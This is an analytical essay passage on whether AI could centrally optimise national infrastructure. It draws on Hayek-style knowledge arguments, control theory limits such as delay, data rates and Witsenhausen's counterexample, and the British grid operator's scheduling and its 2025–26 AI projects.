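Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, make the most careful reply to Hayek. They grant that local knowledge once favoured local decisions, and ask what happens if AI makes that knowledge portable. To answer this, they model ownership among a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain's head office and the people who run two of its branches. Each branch has one physical asset.

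The parties first settle who owns the assets. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as a manager learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce and bargain over the proceeds. Each party's share depends on how much it could add to every smaller group, and the managers cannot team up without headquarters. A manager who owns her ovens can leave with them if bargaining fails, which strengthens her position. Everyone receives only part of the value they create, so they tend to put in too little effort. The better ownership arrangement is the one that gives them stronger reasons to invest.

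The comparison needs three quantities. Let v be the value that a little more effort from a manager adds when she and headquarters work with her branch alone. The coordination multiplier λ is the factor by which that value grows when headquarters directs both branches together. The autonomy parameter α is the fraction of v that she could achieve on her own. Apart from a term that is the same in both cases, her reward for the extra effort is

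λv/6 if headquarters owns both branches, and v/6 + αv/2 if she owns hers.

Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λv/6 > v/6 + αv/2, which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α.

If α = 0.2, central ownership is better whenever joint direction raises the value of her effort by more than 60% (λ > 1.6). It can also be better at a lower λ, because headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns everything.

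Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's assumption that each branch is useless without its manager's knowledge, which she cannot hand over. Even if headquarters owns both branches, when it works with one manager it can use only her branch, so there is nothing to coordinate and λ drops out. With v = £60 and α = 0.2, the manager's reward is as follows.

| | Headquarters owns both branches | Each manager owns her branch |
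|---|---|---|
| Knowledge can move | £10 × λ | £16 |
| Knowledge cannot move | £10 | £16 |

In the bottom row, headquarters has the same incentive under either arrangement, because its equipment is worth nothing without the managers. Local ownership is therefore better, however large the gains from coordination would have been. This is a formal version of Hayek's conclusion, and it depends heavily on the single assumption that knowledge cannot be transferred.

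AI might remove that assumption. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to systems that digitise records, learn experts' habits from recordings of their work, and find patterns that no person could have listed. Once a database or a model holds the manager's knowledge, headquarters can own it along with the ovens, and the top row of the table applies again. Their early examples come from retailing. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central program to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each one would stock.

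A longer version of the model covers N managers and a headquarters that can handle only K of their assets at a time. If the managers are alike, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For five networks and α = 0.2, λ has to exceed 1.3 if headquarters can handle all five, and about 2.2 if it can handle only three. More computing power therefore strengthens the case for central control in this model, but only once the knowledge is portable.

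Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede several forces that work the other way:

- People still read faces, handle objects and cope with rare situations better than machines in many settings. Data are thinnest for rare cases, and in medicine those are where mistakes do the most harm.
- Messages take time and links fail, so a local controller can react faster and more dependably than a distant one.
- Even machines cannot foresee everything, so local AI systems may need the right to decide for themselves when something unexpected happens.
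- Laws on competition, data and professional licensing may keep decisions apart, and people may simply want a human to make some of them.

They expect most of these exceptions to shrink, but this depends on their premise that AI can do all the cognitive work people do. They also allow that local decisions may do better in turbulent periods, and that AI could send knowledge from headquarters to the branches as easily as it collects knowledge from them.

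The model is weak as a reply to the whole case because it treats local knowledge as something that already exists. It handles Hayek's example of the idle machine well, but it does much less well against the claim that competition creates knowledge, since someone has to keep discovering what next year's customers want. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, argues that prediction is not discovery and that a simulated price is not a price anyone has paid. He agrees that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, inside firms and governments as well as on platforms, but thinks such planning works best with a competitive market around it. Walmart's record is consistent with that, since its headquarters plans in great detail while the company buys from suppliers who can sell elsewhere and sells to customers who can leave.

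### A planner with unlimited computing power

In *Max* (2020), the legal scholar Edward Parson usefully separates computing from everything else by imagining an AI planner that can carry out any calculation relevant to running an economy, at no cost. People still choose what to buy, a fair number of them still work, and firms still exist. He then asks what could go wrong, and tries three designs.

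Quantity Max assigns inputs and output quotas to every firm, like an old-fashioned planner. The quantities match perfectly, but managers still have information that Max lacks, and they can use their discretion to cut quality, skim off supplies or mistreat workers. Parson rejects this design because more computing power would not fix managers' incentives.

Price Max sets the price of everything and leaves firms to respond. Managers now gain by finding cheaper inputs and better methods, as they would in a market. But Max needs data on what resources are available, which technologies could use them and what people want. Parson calls data "the weakest and most troublesome link" in the whole thought experiment, and he does not assume Max has it, though he does assume the computing power.

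Pigovian Max is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm third parties. Buyers and sellers agree a price as they do now, and Max adds a tax or subsidy for effects on everyone else, such as pollution. This avoids much of the work of estimating costs and wants, because the market has already set the price. Parson admits that he has, in one sense, returned to Hayek's argument, though his planner also corrects what markets get wrong.

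The most promising design for a planner with limitless computing power relies on a market. *AI Can't Replace Free Markets*, published by the pro-market advocacy site Human Progress, objects to Max because property, prices and profit generate the information an economy needs. This is a serious objection to Price Max, but Pigovian Max keeps all three. Parson worries, though, that people might bargain less hard or game their opening prices if they knew a correction was coming.

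With the question of computing settled, the remaining dispute is about data, and some kinds are harder for a planner to get than others. Parson thinks a planner could probably get what it needs about production, since large firms already coordinate their operations with sensors and accounts. He is less sure about tacit knowledge and anything that depends on people reporting honestly. He assumes these problems are manageable but calls that assumption contestable. Software is getting better at predicting what people will buy, but people sometimes buy things that harm them, so even a perfect forecast of purchases would not show what makes their lives better. Max can also update its prices continually and for each place, and Parson thinks this addresses much of Hayek's point about constant change.

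### What meters record and what they miss

The case against central planning is weaker in several ways for infrastructure than for whole economies. Mises wrote that state and municipal enterprises could keep meaningful accounts as long as a market surrounded them, because it gave them prices for their materials and private firms to compare themselves with. A central optimiser in an ordinary market economy would likewise have market prices for steel, gas and engineers' time. Mises's case against planning regains some force if one owner takes over all the networks, because the price at which a power station buys gas would then be an internal figure that no seller could refuse. But a central optimiser, as defined earlier, need not own anything.

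Infrastructure also has less competition to lose. Hayek said that only a competitive industry could test his claim about managers' constant small adjustments, but competing water suppliers would need duplicate mains down every street, which nobody wants. Parson notes that the high fixed costs of distribution networks tend to produce monopolies. In such industries, Max would do roughly what regulators do when they cap a utility's prices at its costs plus a normal return. The choice is then between two kinds of administrator, so the market's virtues matter little except where firms do compete, as power stations can.

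Instruments can also easily measure much of a network's state, such as voltage, flow and pressure. An ampere is the same in Leeds and Cardiff, so adding up the readings loses none of the differences that Hayek feared statistics would hide. Some knowledge stays local, such as which valve sticks in a frost, but crews can write down much of it and sensors can pick up some of the rest. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument therefore fits this side of infrastructure fairly well. Rare breakdowns are the exception, because there is little data to learn from.

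Data from the networks do not fully show what people want from them. In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Lynne Kiesling names electricity as one of the complex systems, partly physical and partly social, whose regulation depends on this debate. She argues that knowledge consists of perception, interpretation and judgement, and that data are only an incomplete stand-in for it. She does not work through an electrical example, but smart meters offer one. They may show the same half-kilowatt in two houses at six in the evening, when one is keeping a newborn warm and the other is heating an empty room. Likewise, a traffic sensor counts two cars in a queue but cannot detect that one driver is late for an operation and the other for a swim.

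Automatic controllers routinely react to data and act without knowledge grounded in human cognition, so Kiesling goes too far when she writes that AI cannot. But she is right on a narrower point, that a controller cannot get the value of an hour's warmth from a voltage reading. It has to get that value from people, either as a number they enter or through the choices they make.

In an invented example, a grid is short of power for half an hour, and the operator has to switch off heating in 500 of 1,000 homes. Losing heating costs 600 of the households the equivalent of £1 each and the other 400 the equivalent of £6 each. The operator knows only the average, £3, so it picks homes at random, and the total loss is about £1,500. If it knew each household's loss, it would pick 500 of the £1 households, and the total would be £500. No solver can recover the £1,000 difference, because the operator's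 data doesn't show which households are which.

Offering £2 to any household that will go without recovers the whole amount. The 600 accept, the operator needs only 500 of them, and nobody has to explain why. This is Hayek's price system inside a centrally run network, and it suggests that a central optimiser does best when it asks people instead of trying to infer everything about them. The operator still has to guess how many will accept, and some may exaggerate their needs if that pays better.

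Prices are also an imperfect measure of what matters. A poor household may take the £2 because it needs the money, even though it minds sitting in a cold room as much as anyone would. Mises accepted that calculations in money leave things out, such as the beauty of a waterfall that a waterworks might spoil, beyond any loss of tourist trade. Estimates of such values come from surveys and indirect evidence, which Parson calls crude, though he is confident that Max could improve on them. A market doesn't capture the waterfall's beauty either, so the failure of central data to do so is not by itself a reason to prefer a market.

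The argument about knowledge therefore has less force against central control of daily operations than against central long-term planning. Mises granted that an economy in which nothing changed could do without economic calculation, and tomorrow's grid will have nearly the same equipment and customers as today's. A thirty-year plan, however, depends on uses of infrastructure that nobody has thought of yet. No survey in 1990 could have established what households would pay for mobile internet access, because they had never had it. Phone companies found out by selling it.

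## The engineers' case for control in layers

Even if sensors could measure every relevant fact and send it to the centre, a controller would still have to act on those facts before they went out of date, using equipment with limited capabilities. Engineers can use control theory to calculate some of these limits exactly. The theory also provides the most general argument for a single controller.

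Imagine separate controllers for the power, gas and water networks. A central controller that received all their readings could calculate the command each of them would have given, and send it to the same valve or generator. It would then do exactly as well as they do, and it could do better whenever a reading from one network is useful in another. If L is the set of strategies open to the separate controllers, C is the larger set open to the central one, and J(s) is the expected cost of strategy s, then

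min J(s) over C ≤ min J(s) over L,

because every strategy in L is also in C.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that the centre has each reading as soon as the local controller does. Athans (1978), in *Advances and Open Problems on the Control of Large Scale Systems*, pointed out that the standard design methods of the time also assumed that the controller had instant access to every sensor. Engineers still make this assumption. According to Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato (2021), in *Can Decentralized Control Outperform Centralized?*, even engineers who avoid a fully connected controller for practical reasons usually treat it as the upper limit on performance.

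### The cost of dividing information

Witsenhausen's *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968) showed how hard control becomes when just two controllers have different information. Suppose the pressure in a pipe starts away from its target by a random amount x, typically of size σ. The first controller measures x exactly and can change it, but incurs a penalty of k² times the square of the change. The second can make a further correction without penalty, but its gauge has a random error, typically of size 1. The total penalty is the first controller's penalty plus the square of the final deviation.

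A single controller with a memory could solve this easily. It would read x at the first stage, leave it unchanged, and remove it at the second, where acting carries no penalty, so the total penalty would be zero.

Two controllers that cannot communicate do much worse. Take σ = 5 and k = 0.2. The natural choice is a pair of linear rules, in which each correction is proportional to the reading, because a linear rule is provably the best one for problems of this kind when a single controller remembers everything. Here the best linear pair has an average cost of 0.96. Witsenhausen found a nonlinear pair that costs about 0.40:

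1. The first controller moves every positive deviation to +5 and every negative one to −5.
2. The second controller's gauge reads, say, 4.2. With a typical error of 1, the true deviation is almost certainly +5.
3. The second controller subtracts 5, which leaves next to nothing.

In effect, the first controller uses the pressure to send a message. Better designs use more than two levels, but Witsenhausen did not know the best design. Dynamic programming, the usual method for such problems, works backwards from the last decision. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) notes that this method does not apply when the second controller lacks the first one's reading.

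Lu and Li's October 2026 preprint, *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, claims to settle when linear rules are best. For σ = 5, their formula requires k to be at least about 1.98. Below that, no formula built from powers, exponentials and logarithms can describe the best first-stage rule exactly, but Lu and Li do not claim that an approximate rule would perform noticeably worse.

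The counterexample is often, and rightly, treated as a warning about decentralised control. A single controller incurs no penalty, while Witsenhausen proved that even the best divided pair must incur some. He also explained that information is divided in any large physical system, because its control stations are far apart and the links between them have delays, noise and running costs. A national controller depends on those links for every reading and command, so Witsenhausen advised engineers to treat them as part of the system under control.

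AI can help with the mathematics, since a program can search for good nonlinear rules without a formula for them. A reliable cable between the two stations would help more, because it would make the problem easy again.

### Enough responses and enough messages

In the 1950s the British cybernetician Ross Ashby found a limit that comes from counting. Suppose eight different disturbances can hit a system and its controller has two responses, A and B. Suppose also that under either response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then each outcome can occur at most once under A and once under B, so three outcomes could account for at most six disturbances. Eight disturbances therefore leave at least four outcomes, however cleverly the controller chooses. In general,

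number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

The disturbances have three bits of variety and the responses remove one, so at least two remain. Ashby called this limit the law of requisite variety. In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, he related it to a theorem by Claude Shannon on how much error a correction channel can remove.

The law can be an argument against a central system that picks from a list of prepared plans. Ten substations that can each suffer one of eight faults have 8¹⁰ combinations, a little over a billion. Under Ashby's assumption, a controller with 1,000 national plans would leave at least a million different outcomes. Ten local controllers with eight responses each have over a billion joint responses. A central controller that can set every substation separately has just as many, provided that it finds out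 which fault each one has. The law therefore limits crude control, and a central controller can be as fine-grained as its sensors, links and equipment allow.

Better AI could recognise more kinds of disturbance and choose among more responses, but only those that the installed valves and other equipment allow. Ashby's assumption can also fail in a helpful way, as when a large water tank keeps tap pressure the same through many different surges in demand without any response from a controller.

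With Roger Conant, Ashby later proved a theorem that people mostly quote by the title of their 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The theorem counts a regulator as good if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system in different ways, with different results, then always using the right one of those responses makes outcomes more predictable. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always responds to the same state in the same way, and "model" in the theorem means only this fixed rule from states to responses. So the theorem does not show that a central optimiser needs a working model of the whole country, as the title would imply if taken literally.

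A thermostat that fires the boiler whenever the room is below 19 degrees follows such a rule without containing a simulation of the house. "Good" also does not mean useful, since a controller that kept a city permanently blacked out would produce perfectly predictable outcomes. Ashby did not think that a regulator had to know everything. According to the summary in Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, his 1956 textbook includes the case of a system too large to specify fully, which people must regulate without ever knowing it completely.

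A third limit concerns communication. In an unstable system, small errors grow unless they are corrected. Suppose an error doubles at every step, and the controller can locate it only to within a range 10 units wide. Over one step the range doubles to 20, and a new disturbance adds 2 units, as it does at every step. A one-bit message can identify which half of the range contains the error, which narrows the range from 22 to 11. After the next step it is 12, then 13, so the controller slowly loses track of the error. A two-bit message identifies the quarter that contains the error, so the width falls from 10 to 5.5, then to 3.25, and eventually settles near 1. To keep up with an error that doubles at each step, the controller needs more than one bit per step.

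The general result is the data-rate theorem, which *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) traces through several versions. If the i-th unstable pattern of error, or mode, grows by a factor of λᵢ at each step, the controller needs

R > log₂|λ₁| + log₂|λ₂| + …

bits per step, adding up all the modes that grow. Over a noisy link, each of these modes needs its own reliable stream of messages, according to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*.

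Better AI cannot reduce this number, which depends only on the physical system. Engineers can lower it by rebuilding the equipment so that errors grow more slowly. A thousand modes that each double every tenth of a second need a little over 10,000 bits a second, a tiny fraction of what a home broadband connection carries, so the theorem does not seriously obstruct central control while the link works. But if the link fails for ten steps, an error that doubles at each step grows more than a thousandfold. The minimum rate is only enough to keep errors from growing without limit, and keeping them small takes a higher rate.

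### Acting on old readings

Delay is the more serious problem. Suppose a pressure is 10 units too high and a controller subtracts whatever error it reads. With an up-to-date reading, it removes the error in one step. If each reading is one step old, the error runs 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10 and so on indefinitely, because the controller keeps correcting errors that have already gone. If it subtracts only half of each old reading, the error runs 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5 and dies away. A controller with old readings therefore has to react more gently, so it takes longer to correct each new disturbance.

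Ballotta and colleagues calculated the effect for a ring of machines that try to stay in step while random disturbances push them apart. In their simplest model, the control problem splits into separate modes. If λ is the strength of the correction for a mode and τ is the delay, the system is stable only when λ is less than π/(2τ). The variance of the error, a measure of its typical squared size, is

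(1 + sin λτ) / (2λ cos λτ).

With no delay, the variance is 1/(2λ), so a controller can make it arbitrarily small by correcting harder. With a delay of τ, the variance is smallest when λ ≈ 0.74/τ, where it is about 1.53τ. Doubling the delay therefore doubles the smallest variance the controller can achieve.

They then let each machine receive readings from more of its neighbours, with every extra link adding to the delay. The total error was the sum of one part that fell as the machines shared more information and another that rose as the information got older. When the delay grew fast enough with the number of links, machines that used only nearby readings did better than those that used everyone's. This is consistent with the copying argument, since a central controller with late readings cannot copy a local one with fresh readings.

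Central control is sometimes better than local control. Ballotta and colleagues assumed a shared wireless channel, which slows down as more machines use it. *Optimal Network Topology of Multi-Agent Systems subject to Computation and Communication Latency* (2021) also covers the case where the delay stays constant as machines are added, and in that case central control is best. A national network with its own optical fibre may be closer to this second case. Light travels about 200 kilometres through glass fibre in a millisecond, so most of the delay would come from collecting readings, checking them and calculating a plan.

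Faster computers shorten the calculation. A controller can also use old readings and its own recent commands to predict the present state, and AI may improve these predictions. But if a tree brought down a line half a second ago and the latest reading is a second old, that reading does not show the damage.

Even without delay, feedback has a cost, which the American engineer Hendrik Bode worked out in the 1940s. Disturbances come at different frequencies. The evening rise in demand is slow, while a flicker in voltage is fast. For each frequency ω, let S(ω) be the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback divided by its size without. A value of ½ means that feedback halves the effect, and 2 means that feedback doubles it. For a stable linear system whose response fades quickly enough at high frequencies, Bode's integral is

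∫ ln S(ω) dω = 0,

taken over all frequencies from zero upwards. The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so suppression at some frequencies requires amplification at others. If the system is unstable without feedback, the integral is greater than zero and amplification outweighs suppression.

This matters less when the controller can act over a wider range of frequencies. Suppose it halves disturbances over a band one unit wide. If it can spread the amplification evenly over another ten units, disturbances there grow by about 7%. If slow valves or late readings leave it only two units, they grow by about 41%. Local controllers are subject to the same integral, but a controller beside the equipment can usually act over a wider range than one at the far end of a communications link.

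Better tuning moves the amplification to other frequencies without removing it. Forecasting can do more, because Bode's integral covers only reactions to disturbances that have already been measured. An operator who expects a surge in demand at half-time in a football match can start a power station beforehand. Better AI helps get around this limit more clearly than any of the others.

### Fast layers below slow ones

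Engineers usually deal with these limits by dividing decisions according to speed. *Survey of decentralized control methods for large scale systems* (Sandell, Varaiya and colleagues, 1978) reviewed methods for both decentralised and hierarchical control. In the same year Athans, who co-wrote the survey, described how practical designs worked on two levels.

The upper level, which he called strategic or economic, calculates the best operating point for the system. Its model leaves out fast changes or lumps equipment together, and its calculations can be slow and need a lot of computing power because they don't have to run in real time. The lower level, which he called tactical or stabilising, uses closed-loop control to keep the system near that operating point despite disturbances and errors in the model. It has to be extremely reliable, since feedback can make a system unstable when certain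 sensors or actuators fail.

The levels need to run at different speeds. If the lower level settles in ten seconds and the upper one sends new targets every five minutes, the upper level can assume the system meets them immediately. If it sent new targets every five seconds, it would react to half-finished corrections, much like a controller working from old readings.

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave a reason to expect that many systems allow such a division. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called a system nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with each other. One of his examples was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Suppose temperature differences within a room halve every minute and those between rooms halve every hour. After ten minutes,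 the differences within each room are about a thousandth of their original size, while those between rooms have shrunk by only 11%. Someone managing the whole building's heating can then use one temperature per room and ignore the cubicles.

A national optimiser could likewise use one figure for a town's water storage and leave the pressure in each street to a local controller. The optimiser would then have far fewer variables to handle, which helps the case for central optimisation, at least in the upper layer.

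Infrastructure does not always divide so neatly. Athans warned that distance does not necessarily weaken the effect of one part of a system on another, and that fast and slow movements can interact. He gave the example of power networks, where growing interconnection had produced poorly understood behaviour and cascading blackouts. In an earlier survey he concluded that hierarchical theories that left out uncertainty were unlikely to lead to realistic designs, and that designers should allow for delays and errors in the messages between controllers. A single figure for a town's water storage is adequate on an ordinary day, but when a main bursts the optimiser may also need data on which street it is in.

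### Plans by price

Layers can also coordinate separate organisations. A coordinator announces a price for a shared resource, and each organisation works out its best plan at that price and reports it. The coordinator then adjusts the price. Suppose a waterworks and a car-charging company share 90 megawatts. At a price of £p per megawatt-hour, the waterworks' best plan uses 60 − 0.5p megawatts and the charging company's uses 90 − p. The coordinator does not know these formulas. It raises the price by £0.50 for every megawatt of excess demand.

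| Round | Price | Waterworks | Car charging | Excess demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20 | 50 MW | 70 MW | 30 MW |
| 2 | £35 | 42.5 MW | 55 MW | 7.5 MW |
| 3 | £38.75 | 40.6 MW | 51.3 MW | 1.9 MW |
| Limit | £40 | 40 MW | 50 MW | 0 MW |

The final price is the shadow price of the 90-megawatt limit. When each organisation's problem is convex, this procedure finds the same plan as a single optimisation that included the water company's tanks and every car, without giving the coordinator details of either. The search resembles that of the first-order solvers described earlier, except that it takes place between organisations.

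A system can pursue one objective without doing all the work in one computation. This weakens the case for a central optimiser and answers part of Hayek's objection.

The method can fail in several ways. If the coordinator raised the price by £1.50 per megawatt of excess demand instead of 50p, the price would go from £20 to £65, then to £8.75, and swing further each time. All-or-nothing decisions cause a different problem. If a factory takes 50 megawatts below £40 and none above it, and only 30 are available, no price matches supply to demand. An organisation might also return a false plan to get a better price. Each round takes time, so the method suits schedules for the coming hours better than corrections needed within a second.

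The idea came to engineering partly from economics. Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, summarised the mathematics of decisions by agents who each have only part of the information. Athans (1975), in *Survey of Decentralized Control Methods*, saw in that work an interplay between control theory and static ideas from economics and management. Static methods ignore how a system moves from one plan to the next, so a layer that sets prices still needs a faster layer beneath it.

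### When the link breaks

A layered system is safe only if its lower layers keep working without the upper ones. The control theorist Dragoslav Šiljak made this a mathematical requirement in *Large-Scale Dynamic Systems* (1978). He called a system connectively stable if it stays stable however its parts disconnect from each other and reconnect.

Ordinary stability is not enough to meet Šiljak's requirement. Suppose errors in one region grow by themselves and settle only because a neighbouring region corrects them. The two regions are stable together, but the first becomes unstable as soon as the link fails. Suppose instead that each region's controller shrinks its errors at a rate of 3, while its neighbour can add to them at a rate of at most 2. These regions are stable at full connection, at half connection and on their own. A simple way to meet the requirement is therefore to make each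 part correct its own errors faster than its neighbours can add to them.

If a central optimiser loses contact with the equipment, local controllers need to hold the system steady with the last targets they received, or with safe ones that engineers set beforehand. IEEE's *Decentralized control* describes the general trade-off as giving up some performance in return for less communication and better tolerance of faults.

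Local control isn't always enough. Suppose a reservoir's level rises by itself, the only gauge is at station A, and the only pump that can lower it is at station B. If the stations can't communicate, no setting of either controller will stop the rise, because B never receives the reading. Engineers call this a fixed mode, a movement that no choice of separate local controllers can change. Either a link from A to B or a second gauge at B would fix the problem. If the reservoir can overflow within an hour, the second gauge is probably better, because it would keep working if communications failed.

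AI could also improve the local layers. A controller at a substation might recognise more kinds of fault, or keep operating sensibly for longer without instructions. Progress in AI therefore does not necessarily favour central control, unless the extra intelligence needs more data or computing power than a local site can have.

### Parts with different owners

Often nobody can design a whole infrastructure system, although the engineers' argument so far has assumed that somebody can. Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, used two tests to identify systems of this kind. The parts must be useful when separated from the whole, and their owners must actually run them, at least partly, for their own purposes. Size and distance are irrelevant. A missile fails the tests because its motor has no use or management of its own. An air defence network passes if its radars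 and missile batteries can and do operate separately.

National infrastructure clearly passes the test of separate management. It only partly passes the test of independent operation, because a waterworks without electricity may run only as long as its backup generators last.

Maier observed that a system of systems always costs more than a single system built for the same purpose, because parts that can work alone duplicate one another's abilities. This favours central design, but a central optimiser with a poor objective could count such duplication as waste and recommend selling the waterworks' generators.

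In air defence, a central command can see the whole battle and pick the best weapon for each target, which separate batteries cannot do. But it can be overloaded with information, or disabled by an attack on the command centre. Designers therefore provide many fallbacks, down to a single gunner with binoculars.

Decentralised systems are not always more robust, however. Maier compared the telephone system, which had fairly central control, with the Internet, where each node chooses routes from its own estimate of the network's state. The telephone system could guarantee call quality, while the Internet could take on new services more easily. Both proved vulnerable to failures that spread through the whole network. The Internet's methods relied on every node behaving well, and engineers had to choose the methods' settings carefully to prevent collapse. Some of the worst problems in a layered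 power or water system could likewise come from local controllers whose actions are sensible individually but make things worse in combination.

When owners can refuse to cooperate, a designer mainly controls the interfaces, meaning the rules for what the parts send each other. The MPEG video standard specifies how a player decodes a video but not how to compress it, so companies can compete on compression while their products still work together. An infrastructure authority could similarly standardise the messages about prices, limits and planned loads, and let each company choose its own software.

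Maier found that projects often got into trouble when developers overestimated their control and so failed to give participants a reason to take part. He thought a centrally run road-traffic system could bring real benefits by spreading traffic and choosing better routes. But if drivers did not cooperate as planned, he wrote, the system might be useless or worse than no system. Better AI would improve the routes, but it would not by itself give anyone the authority to make drivers follow them.

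IEEE's *Systems Of Systems* lists four types of system by how much authority the centre has. A virtual system has no central authority, and a collaborative one depends on voluntary coordination. An acknowledged system has agreed objectives but limited central powers. In a directed system, the centre manages parts that keep some independence. A central optimiser that controlled equipment across all five networks would need a directed system. Most countries' networks have separate companies and regulators, which makes them closer to collaborative or acknowledged systems. Changing from one type to another takes legislation and contracts, however good the software is.

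Control researchers increasingly treat the people in such systems as part of the control problem. *Control for Societal-scale Challenges* (eds. Annaswamy, Johansson and Pappas, 2023), a roadmap for the IEEE Control Systems Society, urges the field to turn towards problems of this scale as automation spreads into new areas. One strand of this work covers human-cyber-physical systems, in which people, computers and equipment are all part of the same feedback loop, and the classical results need extending to cover them. In Witsenhausen's problem, for example, the random error in the gauge has the same distribution whatever the controllers do, whereas the number of drivers who turn up at a charging station depends on the price the controller has just announced, and perhaps on what happened when they last relied on an announced price.

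## What computers already decide in national networks

The electricity grid is the closest existing thing to a central optimiser. Generation has to match demand at every moment, so one control room needs some authority over equipment that many companies own. In Great Britain that control room belongs to the National Energy System Operator (NESO), a publicly owned body. The system it balances handles 319 terawatt-hours a year, according to *System Security in the Era of Renewables and Balancing* (Woodhouse, 2026).

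### One day on the British grid

| Time before delivery | Decision | Who or what decides | Area | Human approval | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day to four hours | Which plants run | Plant owners, then NESO's engineers | Whole country | Yes | 1 to 2 |
| The last hour or so | Which units change their output | NESO's engineers, with software | Whole country | Yes, singly or in batches | 2 |
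| Seconds | How to correct the frequency | Controllers at batteries and power stations | One site each | No | 3, but local |
| Milliseconds | Whether to disconnect faulty equipment | Protection relays | One line or transformer | No | Not central |

In Britain, owners make most of the choices about which plants run. Woodhouse describes the country as a self-dispatch market with no central "unit commitment", the engineers' term for a single computation that chooses which plants to switch on. In much of the United States, the grid operator runs this computation the day before, and it has to deal with the same all-or-nothing choices as the two-plant example.

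NESO's engineers then compare the owners' plans with forecast demand and schedule extra plants where the margin looks thin. NESO's *Volta* (2025), the registration document for an AI project, describes a mostly manual 47-step process covering the period from a day to four hours ahead. Engineers enter data from several sources and rely heavily on their own expertise. Solvers can now handle linear programmes with more than a billion variables, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to be the main reason people still do this by hand.

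In the last hour or so, the engineers adjust output through the Balancing Mechanism, a market in which generators, batteries and some consumers name their prices for producing or using more or less. Many adjustments deal with bottlenecks. Much of the wind power is in Scotland and the North Sea, but most of the demand is in southern England, so on windy days NESO pays generators north of the bottleneck to stop and others south of it to start. NESO put the cost of balancing at about £3 billion in 2021/22 and £4.1 billion the year after.

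The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) reports that the number of balancing instructions rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000, and presents this as a sign of growing complexity. Software probably caused part of the rise, because NESO's new balancing platform lets an engineer send instructions to many small units at once. The engineer then approves a batch without considering each instruction in it.

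Control room engineers often choose a more expensive unit when a cheaper one could have done the job, which the industry calls a skip. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) puts the average skip rate for batteries at 49% in the first half of 2025 and 38% in the first half of 2026. A central optimiser might save money, but the skip rate overstates how much, because engineers sometimes have good reasons to skip a unit, such as a limit on the local network or doubt about whether the unit is available. Better data, which a faster solver would not have supplied, seem to have contributed to the fall. In November 2025 NESO introduced a better way for batteries to report what they could deliver.

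No engineer can react within seconds, so that work is automatic. The British grid runs at 50 hertz, and the frequency falls when demand exceeds generation because the extra load slows the turbines. Batteries and power stations that have sold NESO a response service measure the frequency on site and react to it. Suppose a battery's owner has promised 50 megawatts when the frequency is half a hertz low, and a proportionate amount when it is closer to normal. At a frequency of f hertz, the battery supplies

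P = 50 × (50 − f) / 0.5 megawatts,

which is 20 megawatts at 49.8 hertz. The frequency is almost the same everywhere on the island, so each battery can detect a national shortage from its own connection and needs no message from the control room. NESO's engineers decide beforehand how much response to buy. Many other grid operators also have a central computer that sends new targets to power stations every few seconds, which is a clearer case of level 3.

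Protection relays work faster still. A relay measures the current and voltage at a line or transformer and, if the readings match the pattern of a fault, opens a circuit breaker, typically within about a tenth of a second. Engineers choose the settings in advance. Each relay protects its own piece of equipment, and several acting at once can contribute to a blackout.

Decisions that cover the whole country are therefore slow, and people approve them, while the fast automatic ones use local measurements. This is close to the layered arrangement that control engineers recommend, but it is only modest evidence that the engineers are right, because grid operators adopted much of it before anyone could send data to a centre quickly enough to make the fast decisions there.

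### AI in the control room

Most of the AI projects of 2025 and 2026 concern the slow, central decisions. NESO's Volta programme includes an Advanced Scheduling Adviser for the 47-step process. NESO budgeted £1 million and ten months from May 2025 to build a prototype with the company Faculty AI. The prototype, a level 1 system, would recommend which plants to schedule for the key points of the next four to 24 hours and explain why. Engineers could change the assumptions and get new recommendations. It would run on historical data, and NESO said it was uncertain whether the technology would be feasible.

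Another part of Volta is a program that predicts demand in real time. NESO's forecasters currently prepare forecasts in half-hour steps, which staff update manually during the day (NESO, 2025). The predictor's summary page, NESO's *Volta* (2025), gives a budget of £1.6 million and projects a possible saving of around £43 million. The projection assumes that the program reduces the forecasting error by 50 megawatts and that each megawatt-hour costs £100. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, 50 × 8,760 × £100 comes to £43.8 million. A program that did well on ordinary afternoons but badly in storms could save far less.

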